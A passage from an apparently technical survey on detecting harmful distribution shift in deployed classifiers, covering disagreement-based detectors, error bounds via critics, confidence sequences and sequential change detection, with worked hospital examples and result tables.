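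A family that is too flexible causes the opposite problem. In the same illustration, more complex curves could fit the source data and still disagree on points very close to it, so even a small shift looked harmful. Ginsberg's thesis notes that with enough flexibility, training a classifier to disagree is the same as training a domain classifier. The classifier can learn to recognize the new cases and reverse f's answers on them without changing its answers on source data. The test then detects any recognizable difference, whether or not it affects the deployed model.

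To prevent this, Ginsberg and colleagues keep training short and reuse the deployed model's original training method. For example, if the hospital trained its model on rotated images, it should train the new classifiers on rotated images too. Otherwise they could learn to disagree on rotated images that the deployed model classifies correctly. The length of training also affects the result, so the operator has to choose it before seeing the new data.

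D3M can also miss harmful shift when its sampled predictions are all confidently wrong in the same way, because they all use the same features from the same network. If the network gives a new type of tumor the same features as healthy tissue, the last layer will treat the two alike, and the model will classify the tumor as healthy with high confidence. Nearly all the sampled predictions will agree, so D3M will raise no alarm. The maximum disagreement rate could even fall if the new images look like especially clear examples of healthy tissue.

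The Detectron has a better chance of detecting this, because its classifiers can change their features as they learn to disagree. But they start as copies of the deployed model and train only briefly, so they may share its blind spot. With ten tissue images, deep ensembles, which combine several networks trained separately from different random starting points, detected the shift at most 14% of the time, although the deployed model had lost 12 points of accuracy.

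## How high could the error be on shifted data without labels?

Without labels, an operator can estimate the model's error or look for an upper bound that the error is unlikely to exceed. Suppose the true error is 10%, 20% and 30% at three new hospitals, and a method estimates 20% at each. The estimate is right on average, but an operator who accepts errors up to 25% would keep using the model at the third hospital. An upper bound should be at least as high as the true error at every hospital, except with a small probability chosen in advance, but it is usually well above the true error.

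Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tested four estimates of a model's error on shifted images, including Garg and colleagues' Average Thresholded Confidence, described earlier. Each understated the error on 70% to 88% of the shifts. If the estimates had been too high and too low equally often, that share would have been about half.

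### Divergence bounds and why they are loose

The classical upper bounds add a distance between the source and target inputs to the source error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, first consider the total variation distance, but nobody can estimate it accurately from samples of arbitrary distributions. They therefore choose a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and look only at where two members of the family disagree. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest gap between any pair's disagreement rates on source and target. Their bound is

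target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ,

where λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier in the family achieves.

The sampling term is 4 × √((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m), where m is the number of unlabeled inputs from each distribution, δ is the failure probability, and d is the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with nine inputs, d is 10. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution and a 1% failure probability, the sampling term is 57 percentage points. Reducing it to five percentage points would take about two million inputs from each distribution.

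Computing the divergence requires finding the worst pair of neural networks, which is computationally infeasible, and a search that stops early underestimates the divergence. If some pair disagrees on every target input and no source input, half the divergence is 100 percentage points, even if the deployed model makes no errors. Calculating λ requires target labels.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 bounds of this general kind. All but three contained a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, and none of the original papers had calculated the whole bound. They then calculated four bounds for neural networks that classify digits and X-rays, under conditions chosen to be favorable. All four put the maximum error above 100%. The analysis penalizes a network according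 to how far training moves its weights from a starting point, and some of the bounds became useful when the researchers set that starting point by first training briefly on part of the data.

### Replacing the true labels with a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg get a much lower limit by bounding the error of one particular model, f, instead of every classifier in a family. They define the disagreement discrepancy between f and another classifier g as

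Δ(f, g) = disagreement rate on the target − disagreement rate on the source.

The derivation has five steps:

1. Let y* be the true labeling rule, which gives the correct class for every input. The error of f is its disagreement rate with y*, so target error = source error + Δ(f, y*). This is exact, but measuring Δ(f, y*) requires target labels.
2. Train a second classifier g, called the critic, to agree with f on source inputs and contradict it on target inputs. The Detectron does something similar, but rewards its classifiers for predicting the true source labels.
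3. Assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true one, Δ(f, y*) ≤ Δ(f, g).
4. It follows that target error ≤ source error + Δ(f, g).
5. Measure both terms on cases not used to train the critic, and add a finite-sample term for the chance that these cases are unrepresentative.

With n_S source cases and n_T target cases, the finite-sample term is

√((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)).

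Source cases matter more because each one affects both the source error and the source disagreement rate, so it can raise or lower the total.

Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of 10,000 source cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of those cases and 12% of 10,000 target inputs. The discrepancy is 12 − 2 = 10 points. With a 1% failure probability, the sampling term is 3.4 points, so the bound on target error is 5 + 10 + 3.4 = 18.4%. The sampling term is far below the 57 points in the divergence bound because the model and critic are fixed before anyone measures them, so the calculation doesn't have to cover every possible pair.

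Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that the assumption in step 3 is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error, which is why they call the bound "almost" provable. They defend the assumption by arguing that the critic is trained to make f fail, whereas nobody chose the true labels for that purpose. A reasonably flexible critic should therefore imply a larger rise in error than the true labels do.

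However, the critic must not be too flexible. If it could be any function, its largest possible discrepancy would be the total variation distance between source and target, which doesn't depend on f. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only linear functions of either the network's internal features or its logits, the scores it gives to each class. The logits contain less information, so using them gives a smaller upper bound on the error but a greater risk that the assumption fails.

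Step 1 also uses the same y* for source and target, so it assumes that the labeling rule hasn't changed. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) writes the bound without this assumption, which adds the term λ from the divergence bounds. Calculating λ requires target labels, so the paper sets it to zero in practice. In the earlier example of two worlds with identical inputs, a model with 5% error in world A would have 13% in world B. Any critic would disagree with the model equally often in both worlds, so the discrepancy would be about zero. With 10,000 cases from each world, the bound on the error in world B would be about 8.4%, well below the true 13%.

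### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, including everyday objects, satellite images and tissue. The shifts included artificial corruption, images from later years or other hospitals, and a change from product photographs to clip art. They set the failure probability at 1%. The table covers 90 combinations of shift and training method and excludes one type of training discussed below.

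| Method | High enough to cover the true error | Average distance from the true error | Average understatement when too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average confidence** | 12% | 10.6 points | 11.8 points |
| **Difference of confidences** | 17% | 10.5 points | 12.2 points |
| **Confidence Optimal Transport** | 26% | 6.9 points | 8.5 points |
| **Average Thresholded Confidence** | 30% | 6.7 points | 8.4 points |
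| **Bound, critic using logits** | 99% | 15.0 points | 0.1 points |
| **Same bound without the finite-sample term** | 76% | 8.3 points | 7.2 points |
| **Bound, critic using features** | 100% | 28.1 points | none |

The bound with logits failed once in 90 cases, about what a 1% failure probability allows. But it was 15 points from the true error on average, which is too loose for an operator with a tolerance of five points. Small samples explain part of this gap. Some target sets had only 68 images, and at that size the finite-sample term alone is more than 18 points.

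The estimates aren't designed as upper bounds, so a fairer comparison adds a safety margin to them. Rosenfeld and Garg set each dataset's margin using the other datasets, aiming to cover the true error on 95% of shifts. With the margin, Average Thresholded Confidence covered it on 94% of shifts, and its average distance from the true error matched the bound's. When it failed, it still understated the error by almost nine points. Collecting more images wouldn't fix those failures, because they come from the type of shift, not sampling noise.

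The bound failed much more often for models trained with domain-adversarial methods, in 25% of cases, as Rosenfeld and Garg had expected. These methods train a network to produce features that look the same for source and target, in the hope that its predictions will transfer. A critic with discrepancy Δ can be used as a domain classifier with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2, by guessing "target" wherever it contradicts f. Training that makes the domains harder to classify therefore also makes it harder for a critic to reach a large discrepancy, whether or not f's predictions are correct.

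With target labels, one can sometimes prove afterwards that the assumption was true. Among shifts with at least 500 target images, Rosenfeld and Garg proved this for 26% using logits and 56% using features. The remaining cases were undecided. An operator without labels can't run this check, so trusting the bound means assuming that a new shift resembles the ones in the experiments.

### A flaw in how the critic learns

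Training by small adjustments requires a smooth loss, and a count of disagreements isn't smooth, so Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that this surrogate is Bayes inconsistent when there are more than two classes. This means that minimizing it may not maximize the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic's form. The Detectron's loss has the same flaw.

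The ideal unrestricted critic contradicts f on every input that is more common in the target than in the source. With K classes, minimizing Rosenfeld and Garg's loss gives a critic that contradicts f only where the source density is below K/(2K − 2) times the target density, or 56% of it for ten classes. With ten classes, this critic therefore agrees with f on an input that is 80% as common in the source as in the target, although it should contradict f there. If source and target have equal weight, the threshold for the Detectron's loss is 1/(K − 1), or 11% for ten classes.

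Marchant and colleagues propose a new disagreement loss,

−log(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the critic gives to f's answer. This loss rewards the critic for lowering p and leaves it free to divide the remaining probability among the other classes.

Their proof that the new loss is Bayes consistent has a gap. For the input that is 80% as common in the source, the loss is smallest when f's answer gets 44% of the probability. If another class gets the remaining 56%, the critic contradicts f, as it should. But if nine classes share the 56% equally, each gets about 6%, so f's answer is still the critic's top choice, even though the loss is the same. The proof fails here because it assumes that a top choice always has more than half the probability, which is true only for two classes. A simple repair for the error bound would be to count the critic as contradicting f whenever f's answer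 gets less than half.

In practice, the new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. For domain-adversarial models, it reduced the bound's failures from 13 to 6. But with either loss, the bound failed more often than it should have when the researchers set a very small failure probability.

None of this disproves Rosenfeld and Garg's theorem, which only assumes that the critic's discrepancy is large enough. It does make that assumption harder to trust, since a badly trained critic gives a bound that is too low. The obvious remedy, a better critic, makes an already loose bound looser. In a separate experiment by Marchant and colleagues on 17 shifts, the true error averaged 39%, while the bound averaged 71% with the old loss and 80% with the new one. The new loss gave a useless bound of 100% for seven shifts, compared with three for the old loss.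 It was also responsible for the only failure, a bound of 44.2% when the true error was 46.5%. (Each of these results comes from a single run.)

Marchant and colleagues also altered some target images slightly to make the bound fail. When they altered half the images in one set of everyday photographs, the model's error was 36%, but the bound was 20% with the old loss and 29% with the new one. A bank facing fraudsters who adapt should therefore not rely on either version of the bound.

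### Other recent bounds

Mishra and Liu tried to tighten the bound. Inputs common in both source and target give the critic conflicting objectives, and in their experiments this made it contradict f more than necessary. Their method, ODD, trains a domain classifier and reduces the reward for contradicting f on target inputs that could easily have come from the source. With logits, and with domain-adversarial models excluded, ODD reduced the bound's average distance from the true error from 15.3 to 11.9 points. However, it covered the true error in only 93% of cases (six failures in 91), compared with 99% (one failure) for the original. It was meant to fail in at most 1% of cases.

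ODD's proof also assumes that the model does no worse on the target than on the source within the region where the two overlap. This assumption can fail under an ordinary covariate shift. In the earlier example where group B grows from 20% to 80% of patients, both groups are common before and after, so every patient is in the overlap, but model 2's error rises from 13% to 37%. ODD might still detect this rise, because it reduces the reward for disagreement in the overlap without removing it. The proof doesn't guarantee that, though.

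Several other results show what a guarantee has to assume:

- **A known type of shift.** Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, give algorithms that estimate the average of an unknown bounded function on new inputs, with proofs of how much data they need. If the function is the model's loss, the result is an estimate of target risk with a guaranteed margin of error, provided that the shift is a covariate shift.
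- **A list of possible shifts.** *Certify or Refuse* (2026) studies models that may decline some cases but must answer a minimum share. It proves that knowing an upper limit on the density ratio is not enough. No valid procedure with only that knowledge can certify every situation that is safe by a fixed margin, however much data it has. The practical certificate therefore covers a finite set of shifts chosen in advance.
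- **Limits on how informative the model is.** *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) considers models that return a list of candidate labels, and bounds how far the share of lists containing the true label can drift from its intended level. The bound uses two extreme cases, one where the model's outputs reveal nothing about the label and one where its probabilities are exactly right. It assumes that the truth lies between them, which was usually but not always so in the experiments.

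*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) also covers changes in the labeling rule and allows the same input to have different outcomes. But a hospital would still need some new outcomes to measure the labeling-rule part of the bound.

### Using a bound to clear a shift

The simplest rule is to compare the bound with the highest error the operator accepts. In the worked example, the bound is 18.4%. If the operator accepts up to 20%, the shift counts as benign, as long as the critic assumption holds and the labeling rule hasn't changed. If the limit is 10%, the result is inconclusive.

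For a tolerance on the *rise* in error, the operator needs only the discrepancy, because the source error cancels out. The finite-sample term then becomes

√((n_S + n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)),

or 2.1 points for 10,000 cases from each distribution. In the worked example, the error could have risen by up to 12.1 points. To clear a shift with a tolerance of five points, the measured discrepancy would have to be 2.9 points or less.

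A high bound doesn't prove that a shift is harmful. In the same two-group example, suppose a critic's predictions differ from the model's on all of group B and nowhere else, which gives a discrepancy of 60 points. Models 1 and 2 both start with 13% error, so with 10,000 cases each has a bound of about 76%, but only model 2 has become worse. Withdrawing every model with a high bound would remove model 1 from service unnecessarily.

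A similar lower bound, based on the critic with the smallest discrepancy, couldn't prove harm either. Using the model f as its own critic gives a discrepancy of zero, so the bound can never be above the source error.

The 1% failure probability limits the chance of wrongly clearing a harmful shift in a single check, if the assumptions hold. Unlike the 5% level of a drift test, it doesn't limit false alarms, so an operator who can't clear a shift still needs some target labels. With 200 randomly chosen cases, an error rate near 13% would have a margin of about five points either way, which is enough to tell models 1 and 2 apart.

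## How can a model's error be tracked continuously without inflating false alarms?

An operator who receives true outcomes can measure the model's error directly. Suppose a hospital learns the outcomes of 100 patients a day and wants an alarm soon after the error rate has risen by more than the tolerance. If it recalculated the error rate and ran an ordinary significance test every morning, the chance of at least one false alarm over the year would be far above 5%, as with repeated drift tests.

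### What repeated looks do to a 5% test

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the chance of a false alarm in a clinical trial that compares two equally effective treatments. As patients join the trial, the researchers repeat a 5% test on all the data collected so far.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| **1** | 5% |
| **5** | 14% |
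| **10** | 19% |
| **20** | 25% |
| **100** | 37% |
| **1,000** | 53% |

The chance of a false alarm approaches 100% if an ordinary significance test is repeated indefinitely as data arrive. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports that, in a simulated survey, running a test at the 5% significance level after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500, gave a false positive in about 35% of simulations.

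Pocock's remedy is to make each test stricter, with a significance level of about 1% per test when ten are planned. This suits a trial with a planned end, but a hospital may use a model for years without knowing how often it will check the model's error. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) finds a related problem in ADWIN, a popular drift detector that adjusts how much recent data it examines. ADWIN limits false alarms within one window of data, but the number of windows keeps growing.

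The hospital could instead divide its 5% among an endless series of tests, giving each later test a smaller share. Podkopaev and Ramdas show in a simulation why this works badly. They generated streams of zeros and ones with a true average of 60% and calculated a lower bound on the average, allowing a 10% chance that the bound was too high. A bound based on the normal distribution met this limit when they calculated it once. When they recalculated it as each stream grew to 1,000 cases, the share of streams where it had ever been too high soon exceeded 10%.

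They then tried two corrections, recalculating the bound after every 25 cases. One halves the allowance at each look, and the other reduces it with the square of the number of looks. After 1,000 cases, the uncorrected bound is about 2 points below the sample average. The gap is about 6 points with the square rule and about 11 with the halving rule, and the latter would stay near 11 however many cases arrived. These wider gaps reduce power, because a real rise in error must be larger before the bound shows it. Both corrections ignore the overlap between looks. For example, 975 of the 1,000 cases at the fortieth look were already included at the thirty-ninth. A bound designed for continuous use was tighter than both at every sample size in the simulation.

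### Confidence sequences and the bet behind them

That bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that are all valid at once. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance that *every* interval in it contains the true value, so the operator can look after each case and stop at any time. For losses between 0 and 1, a formula from Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, gives

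average loss ± 0.85 × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t),

where t is the number of cases so far and α is the chance of error. With 1,000 cases and α = 5%, the margin is 6.5 points. An ordinary interval that also assumes the largest possible variance has a margin of 3.1 points. Howard and colleagues also give a more elaborate version that stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

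The proof works like a bet against a hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model's error rate is at most m. A gambler who doubts this starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each case, multiplies it by

1 + λ(Z − m),

where Z is the loss (1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise) and λ is a stake between 0 and 1/m, chosen before the outcome is known. With m = 10% and λ = 2, a correct prediction multiplies the wealth by 0.8 and a mistake multiplies it by 2.8.

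1. If the true error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1. If the true rate is lower, the average is below 1. So as long as the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to gain, whatever the stakes.
2. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale, and one whose expected next value is the same or lower a supermartingale.
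3. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how high such a process can go if it never becomes negative. A wealth that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. The expected final wealth is still at most 1, so 20 times the probability of getting there can't be more than 1.
4. If the true error rate is 30%, the wealth grows quickly. Ten cases with three mistakes multiply it by 0.8⁷ × 2.8³, or about 4.6, so 20 such cases take it past 20.

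To get a lower bound on the error rate, the operator runs the bet for every possible error rate m at once. The bound is the smallest m for which the wealth has never reached 1/δ, where δ is the chance of a wrong bound that the operator accepts. When the bet is against the true error rate, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, so the chance that the bound is ever too high is also at most δ.

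The same bet also shows how quickly a test can work. If the true error rate is e, a well-chosen stake brings the wealth to 1/δ after roughly

ln(1/δ) / K cases, where K = e ln(e/m) + (1 − e) ln((1 − e)/(1 − m)).

K measures how far the true error rate is from the hypothesized rate. It is small when the two are close, so small increases in error take many cases to detect.

### The alarm rule and its guarantee

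Podkopaev and Ramdas build their test from two bounds:

1. Before deployment, use labeled source cases to calculate an upper bound on the source risk, with a failure probability of δ/2.
2. After deployment, update a lower bound on the target risk whenever new labels arrive, using a confidence sequence with a failure probability of δ/2.
3. Raise an alarm when

lower bound on target risk > upper bound on source risk + tolerance.

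If the true rise in risk is within the tolerance, an alarm can occur only when at least one of the two bounds is wrong. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ, however long the hospital monitors the model.

The guarantee covers covariate shift, label shift, concept shift and any mixture of them, because the test measures losses from true outcomes and doesn't infer them from the inputs. It could detect the move from world A to world B in the earlier example. It does assume that the loss has a known upper limit and that cases are independent. The labels must also represent the cases the operator cares about. (Zhang and colleagues extend the test to situations where labels are scarce.)

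The betting bound assumes that the target risk stays constant after deployment. For data that keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the running risk with a confidence sequence from Howard and colleagues.

### What the test detected

In the simulation with overlapping clouds, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 source cases, which left an uncertainty of about 2.5 points in the source risk. They tried 20 different class mixes, drawing up to 2,000 target cases for each, and repeated this 250 times. Larger harmful shifts took fewer cases to detect. Bounds that adapt to how much the losses vary detected harm more often than bounds based on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the worst case. In another run, the share of class 1 rose in steps from 25% to 85%, and the test on the running risk consistently raised an alarm.

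Another experiment tested a covariate shift designed to make a simple model fail. In the source data, one class sits at a central point and the other forms an arc on one side of it, so a straight line separates them well. In the target data, the arc becomes a full circle around the center, and no straight line can separate the classes well. With a tolerance of ten points, the test raised an alarm after a small number of cases.

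Podkopaev and Ramdas also rechecked the results on corrupted images described earlier. They trained the classifier five times, and translating handwritten digits remained consistently harmful. They also reduced the share of label lists allowed to miss the true label from 10% to 5%, and the heaviest fog was still the only level that consistently set off the alarm.

The simulations provide better evidence because their true risk is known. In the image experiments, a corruption counts as harmful because the test raised an alarm, so those results can't be used to measure how often the test misses harm.

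### A harmful shift that may never trigger the alarm

The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the test detects every harmful shift. Suppose the source error is 10%, the uncertainty in it is 2.5 points and the tolerance is 5 points, so the alarm threshold is 17.5%. If the true target error is 16%, the shift is harmful, because the error has risen by 6 points. But as labels accumulate, the lower bound on the target error settles just below 16% and never reaches 17.5%, unless the bound is wrong.

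To bring the uncertainty below one point, the hospital needs more source labels; more target labels won't help. The uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so if 1,000 source cases gave 2.5 points, the hospital needs more than 6,000. The same effect limits the test in the simulation with overlapping clouds. The shift becomes harmful when class 1 exceeds about 44% of cases, but the test can't be expected to detect it until class 1 reaches about 53%.

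The hospital could also set a fixed limit, such as an error of 15%, so that the rule doesn't depend on an uncertain estimate of the source error. A true error of 16% would eventually set off the alarm, but by the formula above that would take roughly 8,000 labeled cases, or 80 days at 100 a day. The alarm could also be false under the original definition, because a fixed limit doesn't measure the rise in error. If the source error were really 12%, an error of 16% would be a rise of only four points.

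### A long good record delays the alarm

The running risk causes a more serious problem. Suppose the model has an error rate of 10% on its first 10,000 cases, and then the rate jumps to 30%. After n more cases, the running risk is

(1,000 + 0.3n) / (10,000 + n).

The running average error passes the 17.5% threshold only 6,000 cases after the error rises. At 100 patients a day, that takes 60 days, during which the model makes 1,200 extra mistakes. The lower bound passes the threshold even later. If the error had been 30% from the first day, the test would have needed only about 80 cases. The delay is also proportional to the number of good cases before the rise, so after 100,000 good cases it would be 60,000 cases.

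The test is working correctly here. Its null hypothesis concerns the average error over all cases so far, and that average is below the threshold. But the hospital cares about the error on the patients it is treating now.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, therefore test whether the *current* risk has exceeded a fixed limit at any time. They bet against that limit directly and don't need the cases to be independent. But their worst-case detection delay still grows with the time before the shift. One reason is that their formula sets the stake to zero while the average loss so far is below the limit, so in the example it would place no bets for the first 6,000 cases after the jump.

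Timans and colleagues shorten the delay by using a sliding window of recent cases. They warn that this makes false alarms more likely if the recent cases are misleading. If the window affects only the size of the stakes, the guarantee still holds, because each stake still depends only on past cases. If the test also drops old cases from the wealth, it effectively restarts repeatedly, and Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms over the whole run.

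They tested the method on satellite images, with a model trained on 11 years of images and monitored on the next five. Their method had the shortest delays among those with a false-alarm guarantee. Comparing the raw running average with the limit rejected some acceptable settings too early. Because that comparison didn't use a confidence bound, it provides little evidence about Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule.

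### Restarting the test to find a change point

The hospital can avoid the effect of a long good record by starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. The test that starts when the error rate jumps to 30% uses only cases from then on. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention this method, which comes from Lorden (1971).

Starting new tests weakens the guarantee because each one adds another chance of a false alarm, so one will eventually occur. Lorden's result guarantees only that the *average* time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ. With δ = 5%, this minimum is 20 cases, or about five hours at this hospital. Raising it to 10,000 cases requires δ = 0.01%, and each test then needs more evidence before it raises an alarm.

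*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) also describes a way to keep a lifetime limit on false alarms while restarting. Later tests get smaller shares of δ, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Farran gives a test that starts at case k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), so a test starting at case 10,000 has to reach a wealth of about two billion instead of 20. This takes only about seven times as long, because wealth grows exponentially when the error is too high.

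The table applies the formula for K to the example, where the error is 10% over 10,000 cases before the jump and the limit is 17.5%. The delays for the restarted tests are approximate and assume well-chosen stakes. The delays for the running risk are minimums.

| Method and false-alarm guarantee | Delay if error jumps to 30% | Delay if error jumps to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Running risk, at most 5% chance ever** | over 6,000 cases | over 30,000 cases |
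| **Restarts, average of at least 20 cases** | 60 | 1,400 |
| **Restarts, average of at least 10,000 cases** | 200 | 4,400 |
| **Restarts, average of at least 1,000,000 cases** | 300 | 6,600 |
| **Weighted restarts, at most 5% chance ever** | 460 | 10,300 |

For a large jump in error, switching from an average of 10,000 cases between false alarms to the stricter 5% lifetime limit on the chance of any false alarm delays detection at this hospital by less than three days. For a jump to 20%, the same switch delays detection by about two months, and the hospital might prefer an occasional false alarm.

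An average time to a false alarm can be hard to interpret, because a false alarm could still come in the first week. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, prove a more useful limit for detectors of this kind. If the guaranteed average is A cases, the chance of a false alarm within the first m cases is at most m/A. If A is one million, the hospital's chance of a false alarm in its first year, or 36,500 cases, is below 4%. Their detectors add up the wealth of all the restarted bets. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) had developed this approach in *E-detectors*, with explicit limits on the average detection delay.

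Restarted tests also differ in which changes they detect. Shekhar and Ramdas start a new confidence sequence at each case and raise an alarm when no single value lies in all of them. This detects any change in the error rate, including an improvement. In a second version, the operator specifies a range of acceptable error rates in advance, and the test raises an alarm only if there is evidence that the error rate is outside it. This criterion is much closer to the definition of harm by risk and tolerance.

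*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) shows the practical difference on American mortgages. The models predict which borrowers will repay early, and Xu monitored how strongly early repayment depended on their scores. One model was retrained every January, and the other stayed as it was in 2015. From January 2016 to August 2025, a test with a single start and a 5% lifetime limit on the chance of a false alarm checked whether this relation had fallen below a set boundary. It raised no alarm for either model. A restarted test for any change raised an alarm in April 2018 for the frozen model, where the relation had weakened, and in August 2019 for the retrained one, where it had strengthened.

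The restarted test guaranteed an average of only 20 months before a false alarm. But when Xu simulated the same 116 months with an unchanging relation, the test raised an alarm in only about 2% to 4% of runs, so the guarantee was very cautious and the two alarms probably reflect real changes. Neither alarm is evidence of harm. The relation grew stronger in 2019 rather than deteriorating, and the frozen model's average over the whole period stayed above the boundary, though an average over almost ten years could hide a recent decline.

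## How well does continuous tracking work with few labels or none?

The running-risk test needs true outcomes, which a hospital may receive late or for only a few patients. The hospital could instead train a second model to predict the first model's errors, and track those predictions. This takes very little effort, but it can't detect a change in outcomes that leaves the inputs the same. A few true outcomes can correct the predictions and reveal such a change.

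### Tracking predicted errors

An error estimator is a second model trained to predict the first model's error from the input. The simplest way to use one is the plug-in method, which applies the running-risk test to predicted errors instead of true ones.

The plug-in method works badly when the estimator is weak, because its predictions stay close to the overall average. In the earlier two-group example, model 2 does much worse on group B, so its error rises from 13% to 37% when that group grows from 20% to 80% of patients. A weak estimator might predict an error of 12% on group A and 17% on group B, so the average predicted error would rise only from 13% to 16%. With a tolerance of five points, the hospital would get no alarm.

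The estimator has still ranked the two groups correctly. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, rely on this ranking instead of the size of the predictions:

1. Train the error estimator on labeled source cases that the developers did not use to train the model.
2. On further labeled source cases, choose a threshold for true error and a threshold for predicted error. Cases above the true-error threshold are "high-error" cases, and the monitor flags cases above the predicted-error threshold. Try a grid of threshold pairs, keep those where at most 20% of flagged cases turn out to have low error, and pick the pair that catches the largest share of high-error cases.
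3. After deployment, run the estimator on every new case and track the share of cases it flags.
4. Subtract the share of source cases that were false discoveries, meaning flagged cases with low true error. Also subtract a margin for sampling error, using a confidence sequence. The result is a lower bound on the share of high-error cases so far.
5. Raise an alarm when this lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the share of high-error source cases by more than the tolerance.

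Step 4 should subtract the false discoveries among the new cases, but nobody can count those without labels. The method therefore assumes that

share of false discoveries in use ≤ share of false discoveries in the source.

If this holds on average at every point during monitoring, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen limit.

### When the assumption fails

Suppose the model is wrong about 12 of every 100 source patients. The estimator flags ten patients, eight of whom the model is wrong about, and misses the other four mistakes. With a tolerance of five points and plenty of data, the hospital gets an alarm when the lower bound passes 17%.

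| Change in the patients | Share flagged | Lower bound | True error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10% | 8% | 12% | No alarm |
| **Flagged kind of patient becomes twice as common** | 20% | 18% | 19.6% | Correct alarm |
| **Unusual patients arrive, and the model is right about them** | 20% | 18% | 10.7% | False alarm |
| **Outcomes change for some unflagged patients** | 10% | 8% | 20% | Missed harm |

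The unusual patients, a ninth of the total, violate the assumption. The estimator flags all of them because it was trained on few like them, so false discoveries rise from 2% to about 13%, but the method still subtracts only 2%. Collecting more data would make this false alarm more likely.

The change in outcomes is a concept shift, so the estimator flags the same patients as before. This doesn't violate the assumption. The guarantee limits only false alarms, so it can hold while the monitor misses a serious rise in error.

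Even the correct alarm in the table violates the assumption, because false discoveries double from 2% to 4%. The lower bound is still valid because it leaves out the 3.6% of patients whose mistakes the estimator missed, which more than offsets the increase. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses this offset to weaken the assumption, allowing false discoveries to increase by as much as the share of high-error cases that the monitor misses. It also replaces the error estimator with the model's own uncertainty, one minus its highest class probability, so there is no second model to train.

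It is uncertain how often the original assumption holds. Amoukou and colleagues found that it held in about half of their test cases, and that the excess in the other half was often less than one percentage point. An excess that small hardly matters with a tolerance of five points. But in their main experiments they set the tolerance to zero, so even a small excess can eventually cause a false alarm.

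Schirmer and colleagues found that the original assumption failed in nearly every practical setting they tried, while their weaker one mostly held. Most of those settings involved models that kept adapting to new data, which the original method was not designed for. The weaker assumption failed throughout one test, which used a fixed model and very noisy images. An operator can't check either assumption without labels for the target data.

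### Label-free tracking compared with the plug-in method

Most of the results that Amoukou and colleagues report come from a more sensitive version of their test. It compares the lower bound with the share of source cases that were both flagged and high-error, which is 8% in the example instead of 12%. That share and the source false discoveries add up to the share of source cases flagged, so the correction for false discoveries cancels out. Apart from sampling margins, the alarm rule becomes

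share flagged in use > share flagged in the source + tolerance.

This is a one-sided drift test on the share of flagged cases. Its guarantee covers only the mistakes that the estimator flags. If the model's mistakes increase among flagged patients and decrease by the same number among unflagged ones, the test could raise an alarm even though the total error is the same.

One experiment used a classifier of celebrity photographs that does badly on blond men, and partway through the stream the researchers switched to showing it mostly blond men. The error estimator explained only about 35% of the variation in the classifier's error on source data. The plug-in method raised its alarm much later than the same test would have with true errors, while tracking the flagged share raised an alarm much closer to when its own labeled version did. However, the estimator's labeled data came from the same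 collection of photographs, so it could learn that the classifier did badly on blond men, whereas a hospital has no labeled examples of a kind of patient it has never treated.

A larger experiment used data on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. To create each shift, the researchers removed most of the training cases on one side of a feature's median, or all those in one category, and gradually brought such cases back after deployment. They measured power and the false discovery proportion, here the share of alarms that were false.

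| | Power | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic shifts, flagged share** | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| **Synthetic shifts, plug-in method** | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| **US census data, flagged share** | 0.48 | 0.019 |
| **US census data, plug-in method** | 0.01 | 0.19 |

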